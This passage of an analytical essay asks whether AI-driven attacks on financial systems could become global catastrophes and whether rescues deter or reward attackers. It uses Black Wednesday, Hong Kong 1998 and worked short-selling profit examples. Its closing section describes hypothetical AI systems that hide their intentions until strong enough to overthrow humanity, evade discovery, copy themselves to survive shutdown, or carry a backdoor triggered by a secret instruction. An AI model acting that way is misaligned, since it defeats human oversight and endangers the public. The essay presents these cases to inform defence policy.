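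The authorities may also respond too slowly. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Even the quick decision to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors came two days after the bank closed. The authorities also have to watch the whole system, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks build their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

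The size of a rescue is mainly a problem when the rescue has to cover losses and not just a shortage of cash, because the government then has to borrow the money or raise taxes. Most rich countries could afford the typical rescue on its own, since borrowing 6.7% of GDP at 5% interest costs about a third of 1% of GDP a year. But tax revenue falls sharply in a crisis just as spending rises, and lenders may already doubt that the government can repay its existing debt.

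For this reason, the Bank of England's warning that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond is directly relevant to the third premise. In the same report, the Bank said that several weaknesses in the financial system were now more likely to cause trouble at the same time. An attacker could bring this about by making investors doubt a government's bonds and attacking the country's banks in the same week. The government would then have to borrow from investors who already doubted its bonds.

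An attack on several countries would also make it harder for central banks to help each other. In 2001 the Fed arranged to supply dollars to the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada to lend to their own banks. A country without such an arrangement may run out of foreign currency, as Iceland did in 2008. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders".

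British authorities do not seem to assume that the third premise holds. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities must coordinate their response to several simultaneous cyber incidents.

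The premise is therefore strongest when a large, rich country's banks are sound but short of cash in its own currency. It is much weaker when losses are heavy, when a small country's banks borrow in foreign currencies, or when nobody can trust the banks' records.

### From a recession to a global catastrophe

Whether the lasting harm would be small depends on what one compares it with, but it would not be small by ordinary standards if an attack caused a typical banking crisis. Lost output after such a crisis in a rich country adds up to nearly a third of a year's GDP, or about $10 trillion for the United States. Millions of people could lose their jobs, and some would never get back to their earlier earnings.

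People who study catastrophic risks are usually concerned with something worse than a recession. In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that an event would count as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of economic damage. A bad recession does close to that much economic damage but kills far fewer than 10 million people. Several other things would have to go wrong for a financial attack to kill that many.

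1. Payments would have to stop in many countries at once, and for weeks.
2. People and governments would have to fail to find other ways to pay.
3. Supplies of food, medicine or power would have to break down as a result, or the crisis would have to lead to a war.

Two past bank closures provide some evidence about the first two steps. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. People still bought food, partly because cards worked inside the country. In 1970 a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. The Irish went on paying each other with checks that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and pub owners decided whose checks to trust. That might be harder in a modern city, where strangers do most of their business electronically. But a government could also ration essential goods, issue temporary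 money or order suppliers to deliver now and settle the bills later.

The third step is difficult because a financial crisis leaves farms, power stations and hospitals standing. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and thousands of banks failed. The Depression caused great misery, but most of the country's physical capacity to produce things survived.

It is easier to imagine a financial crisis leading to deaths through its political effects. Mass unemployment and the German banking crisis of 1931 helped the Nazi Party gain votes, although historians disagree about how much. A government might also retaliate against a state it blamed for an attack on its banks, and it could blame the wrong state. In either case, most of the deaths would come from the war that followed, and many people would have chances to prevent that war.

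An attacker that could also cut off electricity and communications for weeks would remove most of the substitutes for a working bank. But a blackout that long would endanger far more lives than the bank failures, and the attacker could cause it without attacking the financial system.

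## Whether rescues deter attackers or reward them

Most people who attack a market would want money rather than a catastrophe, and some could make more if they knew that the authorities would repair the damage. The argument that rescues reward attackers rests on this possibility and resembles a much older worry about rescues.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A bank that expects a rescue may rely more on short-term borrowing, which lets it grow faster but can vanish in a panic. Letting reckless banks fail would discourage this, but *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) explains why authorities find that hard when many banks have taken the same risk.

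Their explanation starts from the fact that rescue tools are imprecise. When a central bank cuts interest rates to help troubled banks, savers everywhere lose income and some bad projects get funding. Part of that cost is the same whether two banks need help or twenty, so the authorities have good reason to act only when many banks are in trouble.

Suppose there are ten banks. A rescue costs the economy $50 billion however many banks it saves, and each bank failure costs $10 billion, so the authorities step in if at least six banks are about to fail. A cautious bank earns $80 million a year. A risky one earns $120 million in nine years out of ten. In the tenth there is a crisis, and the risky bank loses $600 million without a rescue or breaks even with one.

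| Other banks taking the risk | In a crisis | Average yearly profit from taking the risk | Yearly profit from caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | No rescue | $48 million | $80 million |
| Five or more | Rescue | $108 million | $80 million |

In Farhi and Tirole's model, each bank does best by copying the others, and banks even choose investments that will go wrong at the same time. They quote Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance". Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt. They argue that breaking up large banks would not help, because ten small banks can take the same risk as one large one.

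An attacker who has bet on a fall profits only if a crisis comes, unlike a reckless bank, which profits in the good years and would rather avoid one. But moral hazard makes the attacker's job easier, because it leads banks to take on more debt that lenders can withdraw and to hold more of the same investments. An attacker who wanted a rescue would also have a reason to attack many banks at once, since the authorities might let a single bank fail.

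### What a rescue adds to the profit

Suppose an attacker sells a share short at $100 and then drives the price down, perhaps by spreading false news. When the price reaches its low, the attacker buys two shares, one to close the short position and one to keep.

| Backstop | Lowest price | Price afterwards | Gain on the short position | Gain on the second share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
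| None | $90 | Unknown | $10 | A gamble | $10, plus or minus the gamble |
| Late but certain rescue | $90 | $99 | $10 | $9 | $19 |
| Early halt | $97 | $99.50 | $3 | $2.50 | $5.50 |

The late rescue nearly doubles the profit because it turns the gamble into a second safe bet. The early halt removes almost half of the profit the attacker could make with no backstop. A backstop therefore deters this attacker if it limits the fall, but rewards it if it only guarantees the recovery.

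The second bet can be very profitable. In September 2022, the Bank of England began buying gilts after a crash that nobody had caused on purpose. The price of a 30-year gilt rose by roughly a fifth in a day, so anyone who had bought the day before made a large profit.

Suppose the attack also costs $4 a share to carry out, and the authorities have a 20% chance of identifying the attacker, freezing the whole gain and imposing a fine of $20 a share. The attacker's average profit per share is then 80% of the gain, minus $4 for the expected fine and $4 for the cost of the attack. That comes to zero with no backstop, $7.20 with the late rescue and a loss of $3.60 with the early halt. To make the attack unprofitable, the authorities would have to catch the attacker at least 38% of the time with the late rescue, but only 6% of the time with the early halt.

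Canceling trades could reduce the attacker's profit even further. If the exchange canceled both purchases at $90, the attacker would have to close its short position at $99 and would earn only $1. But exchanges usually cancel only trades at absurd prices, as they did in May 2010. Canceling a trade in shares also does not cancel a bet on those shares in another market.

The attacker would earn the $19 only if the price fell to $90, and nobody would willingly sell at $90 if everybody knew that the price would return to $99. Suppose investors see a 90% chance of a rescue that restores the price to $99 and a 10% chance that the share will end up at $80. They will pay up to 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 80 = $97.10, so the price should stop falling there. The expected rescue would limit the fall much as an early halt does, and the attacker would earn only $4.80 even if the rescue came.

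An attacker can make a large profit from a recovery only if the attacker is more confident of it than other investors are, or if people have to sell while would-be buyers have no money. Mark Jakob, who wrote the Emulex hoax, had the first advantage because he knew the news was false, and he made most of his money by buying near the bottom. No authority had to rescue Emulex, so his case is better evidence that recoveries give attackers an incentive than that rescues do.

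### Sterling, September 1992

Currency crises provide better evidence about rescues, because the authorities trade against the attackers. In 1992 Britain belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), in which European governments kept their currencies within agreed limits against one another. If the pound fell to its floor, the Bank of England had to buy pounds at that price with its foreign currency reserves.

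This gave speculators an unusually good bet. Large sales normally push down the price the seller receives, but here the central bank was buying at a fixed price. Suppose a fund borrowed £100 million and sold it at the floor. If the pound then dropped by 15%, the fund could buy back the pounds for 15% less foreign currency than it had received. If the pound stayed at the floor, the fund lost little more than the interest. Even at 15% a year, borrowing £100 million for a week costs only about £290,000, so the bet was worth making if the chance of a devaluation that week was above 2%.

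The best-known speculator was George Soros. His Quantum fund had about $7 billion and borrowed to increase its bets, with help from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, as a former employee of the bank recalled in IFR.

Naef's *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* uses the Bank of England's archives to reconstruct September 16, the day of the crisis. The evening before, news agencies had reported remarks by Helmut Schlesinger, the head of Germany's central bank, implying that more currencies might have to devalue. The pound fell below its floor overnight, and by 9 a.m. the Bank of England had spent over £1 billion. The government hesitated to raise interest rates because many voters had mortgages. It announced an increase from 10% to 12% at 11 a.m., more than an hour later than usual for such announcements, and a second increase, to 15%, at 2:15 p.m. Neither worked, and Britain left the ERM that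 evening.

The Bank of England spent $22 billion of reserves that day. Over August and September it sold almost $40 billion, according to The Herald. The pounds it had bought were soon worth less than it had paid. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered*, a minute the government released in 2005, put the loss at £3.3 billion. Officials compared the reserves with what they would have been worth had the Bank never intervened, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*.

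That money went to the people who had sold pounds, and each extra hour of defense let speculators sell more at the old price. Soros reportedly made £1 billion (University of Portsmouth), and in 2016 he wrote of a "substantial profit" from a 15% devaluation (Fortune, 2016). The Treasury's papers suggest that ministers would have done better to leave the ERM as soon as the crisis broke (The Independent, *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*).

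France's central bank spent $35 billion defending the franc between September 17 and 25, more than Britain had spent on Black Wednesday, but the franc held. Over the next 23 trading days the bank bought back all the reserves. Naef calculates that it had sold German marks for 71.7 billion francs and bought them back for 70.6 billion, a profit of about 1.1 billion francs. Speculators who had sold francs had to pay slightly more to buy them back, on top of the interest. France had more help from Germany than Britain did, and its government was more willing to accept the economic cost of staying in.

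An attacker therefore gains most from a backstop that the authorities promise and then abandon. It can sell to them at a good price while building its position, then profit from the sudden fall when they stop buying. But the pound was overvalued that summer, and most sellers were betting on a devaluation they had good reason to expect. The crisis shows that a public defense can pay the people betting against it, whether or not they are manipulating the market.

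### How one large trader emboldens the rest

Soros could not have broken the peg alone, because his fund was much smaller than the reserves Britain spent. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) mathematically models how much difference a single large trader makes.

In the model, a peg of strength θ breaks if the traders who attack it control at least a fraction θ of the money available for the attack. Attacking costs each trader t, which is mostly interest, and pays 1 if the peg breaks. Each trader has slightly different information about θ.

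In a market with only small traders, a trader whose information puts the peg right on the borderline treats every fraction of others attacking, from zero to one, as equally likely. The chance that enough of them attack to break a peg of strength θ is then 1 − θ, and joining in is worthwhile if that is greater than the cost t. Pegs weaker than 1 − t therefore break, and stronger ones survive. If the cost is 0.3, a peg with a strength of 0.6 breaks, but one with a strength of 0.8 survives because traders fear attacking alone, even though they could break it if they all attacked.

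A single well-informed trader who controlled all the money would have no such fear and would break both pegs. A trader who controls only part of the money has a smaller effect. Small traders become more willing to attack because they know that a large part of the money will move together, especially if the large trader is better informed than they are. The effect is much stronger if the large trader goes first and the others can see its position. Publishing large traders' positions, which regulators proposed after the crises of the late 1990s, could therefore help attackers coordinate.

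Thousands of copies of one AI agent under a single operator would count as one large trader in this model, however many accounts they used. Danielsson and Uthemann write that short selling is more profitable when more investors take part, and they suspect AI systems will be better than people at finding ways to exploit this.

But the model also contains the best theoretical case for deterrence. If a promise of extra reserves raises a peg's strength from 0.6 to 0.8, small traders stay away rather than attack and lose, so the authorities never have to spend the money. A higher interest rate has a similar effect by raising t.

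The evidence on large traders is mixed. Corsetti and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study of Asia up to late 1997, which found that hedge funds followed other investors instead of leading them. Other research found that large traders' positions helped predict swings in exchange rates, but did not find that the traders consistently made money.

### Hong Kong, August 1998

Hong Kong kept its dollar at about 7.8 to the US dollar. When people sold Hong Kong dollars, the amount of cash in the banking system shrank automatically and interest rates rose. Norman Chan, who later ran the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes the system's hardest test in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019).

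This defense worked in October 1997, when overnight interest rates briefly reached almost 300% a year and speculators retreated. At that rate, borrowing HK$100 million costs about HK$820,000 a day. But the one-month rate stayed above 10% for months, and property prices fell by almost half within a year.

By August 1998 the speculators had changed their method. According to Chan, they borrowed around HK$30 billion in the quiet months before the attack, so that a jump in interest rates would do them little harm, and used futures to bet on a fall in the Hang Seng share index. Selling their Hong Kong dollars would then raise interest rates and lower share prices, so the futures would pay even if the currency never moved. HKMA officials called this the double play. It was a linked bet, like the one that India's regulator accused Jane Street of making, and it relied on the official defense of the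 currency, which speculators could plan around because it was automatic.

The government responded on August 14 by buying shares, which nobody had expected. That morning, its Financial Services Bureau called the heads of the city's three largest stockbrokers to a breakfast meeting, where they were surprised to find only Chan. He asked them to switch off their phones and took them to the HKMA's office, where they learned of the plan. The index rose 8.5% before the news was public. A few days later, Joseph Yam, then the HKMA's chief executive, explained in *Why We Intervened* (Yam, 1998) that the authorities wanted manipulators to understand that they "may stand to lose money instead".

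Over ten trading days, the government spent HK$118 billion, about 18% of its reserve fund, on the shares in the index. On the last day, August 28, it bought almost all of the HK$79 billion in shares sold. The index closed at 7,830, up 18% over the ten days. Chan believed that the speculators had been aiming for 4,000. Someone who had bet on a fall when the index was around 6,600 would have gained 2,600 points if it had reached 4,000, but was losing more than 1,200 points at the close.

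In Britain, the authorities had held a price at its floor, so the speculators risked little more than interest. In Hong Kong, the authorities pushed the price up against speculators who would have to buy later. Secrecy mattered because speculators who knew the plan could have bought shares first. The government had said it would intervene only under "very strict and very narrowly defined" conditions, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Transcript of Financial Secretary's press briefing*. The double play was one of those conditions, so anyone planning another would be less surprised by an intervention.

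Hong Kong was also lucky. When the government stopped buying, more than 100,000 futures contracts were still open, and it could not get the exchange's clearing house to enforce the normal two-day deadline for delivering the shares that short sellers had sold on August 28. But Russia had defaulted on its debts on August 17, and banks that had lost money there cut their lending to hedge funds, which then had to close their bets in Asia too. Most speculators had left by the end of October.

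The operation eventually made money. By 2002 the government had received HK$140.4 billion from selling shares and HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and it still held shares worth HK$51.3 billion, according to Chan's sequel, also called *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019).

Most of this account comes from the officials who ran the operation. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) is more skeptical and points out that people disagree about which trades count as manipulation. The market had already lost half its value in a year as a property bubble burst, so an honest investor could have expected it to fall further. Some speculators had placed their bets earlier in the year, perhaps at higher prices, and may have made a profit.

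### The bombing of a football team's bus

The speculators of the 1990s could build enormous positions because their trading was mostly legal. A criminal attack is harder to profit from, as a case in Germany shows.

On April 11, 2017, three bombs went off beside the bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund, wounding a player. The attacker was Sergej W., a 28-year-old who hoped to profit from a fall in the club's shares. He had taken out a loan of €78,000, and someone using the team hotel's internet connection had bought 15,000 options on the shares a few hours before the attack, according to The Irish Times. Letters near the scene falsely blamed Islamists.

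Police traced the Dortmund bus attacker through the options he had bought. Employees of the online bank Comdirect had reported the purchase to the police because they suspected money laundering, according to Middle East Eye's *German-Russian man arrested over staging Dortmund attack 'to make money'*. He was arrested ten days after the attack. A court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). Reports of what he could have gained range from half a million to €4 million, but the shares rose after the attack, according to UATV.

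Such schemes seem to be rare, though undetected ones would not be counted. *Taking Stock*, an essay by a researcher at the British defense institute RUSI, describes this as surprising because it is usually easier to hurt a company than to help it. The essay also discusses rumors that al-Qaeda had bet on falling share prices before September 11, 2001. The official American inquiry found no evidence that anyone had profited from advance knowledge of the attacks. Someone had bought options that would gain if airline shares fell, but the buyer had no conceivable connection to the attackers.

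The inquiry's finding also suggests that surveillance may be less able to identify an attacker who causes a wider fall. A large bet against one football club stands out, but thousands of investors bet against the whole market to protect their savings, and after a crash all of them have made money on those bets.

### Four kinds of attacker

None of these cases involved AI, and AI could change who attacks and what they want. The table shows how the two kinds of backstop affect four possible attackers.

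| Attacker | Late but dependable rescue | Early limit on the fall |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's profit-seeking agent | Rewards | Deters, if the agent has learned that the gain is small |
| A criminal using AI | Rewards, if the criminal can wait for the recovery | Deters |
| An AI gathering resources for itself | Adds to the profit, but not to the safety | Deters |
| A state or AI that wants disruption | Deters only if it makes the disruption brief | Deters, unless the halt itself is disruptive |

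**A firm's profit-seeking agent** fits the worked example best. It already has an account, plenty of money and a legitimate reason to trade, all of which Sergej W. lacked. If price falls in its training data usually ended in a rescue, it could learn to buy at the bottom, which is harmless and even helpful. But it could also learn to cause the falls, a risk the Bank of England warned about in April 2025.

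Fines deter an AI trading agent only if they affect what it learns. An agent that has never lost money to a fine in training has no reason to avoid one, but its owners do, because they could lose their license as well as the profit. If the agent's bets go wrong and the firm needs a rescue, the owners usually lose most of what they have, as the partners in LTCM did. Lenders who expect a rescue have less to fear, so they may not ask what the agent is doing.

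A criminal using AI still needs an account in somebody's name and cash for collateral. With $1 million and a broker that requires 10% collateral, the criminal can sell $10 million worth of shares short and double the money if the price falls 10%. But a 5% rise before the attack would use up half the collateral and bring a margin call. Buying options avoids margin calls, but options expire, and buying many at once attracts attention.

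AI could help criminals create fake identities and spread purchases over many accounts, but most criminals have easier ways to make money. Someone who can break into a company's computers can demand a ransom for its data. The payment doesn't depend on what other investors do, and no exchange can cancel it. Betting on the company's share price makes more sense as extra income for someone who already plans to attack.

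**An AI gathering resources for itself** is the most speculative of the four. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems as capable as people want to overthrow humanity. It estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could make money by trading, among other ways, and recruit human allies to rent servers and own property for them.

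Human allies could also open brokerage accounts, so requiring a name and an address would not keep such an AI out. But crashing a market would be an odd way for it to earn money. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems mostly behave well until they are strong enough to win, because people could still shut many of them down. A crash would invite an investigation that could expose them, and it might leave the firms on the other side of their trades unable to pay. Ordinary trading, paid work and fraud would attract less attention. A dependable rescue would make the crash more profitable but would not reduce the risk of discovery.

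An attack would be more tempting for an AI that needed a large sum quickly and didn't expect to stay hidden for long. But like a criminal, it would have trouble finding enough collateral. Even the hedge funds of 1998, which used investment banks to hide, had to give up when those banks stopped lending.

The incentive argument doesn't apply to an attacker who wants disruption rather than money. A hostile state gains nothing from the rebound, and losing money on the attack may not bother it. It needs no short position, so there may be no suspicious trades for a bank's employees to report. It might not even need a trading account. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an attacker could corrupt a firm's own AI system to behave normally until it receives a secret instruction.

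The resilience argument matters more for this attacker. If the effects of every attack on a country's markets fade within an hour, attacking them is a waste of effort. But an attack can succeed even if prices recover. A state that wants to drain an opponent's finances may regard a bank rescue as a success, and one that wants to frighten the public may be satisfied with a closed stock exchange. The best defense would be quick and cheap, so that the attacker achieves little. Catching the attacker afterwards might not help much, because a court can't imprison a state, and an AI that has copied itself elsewhere may survive being shut down.
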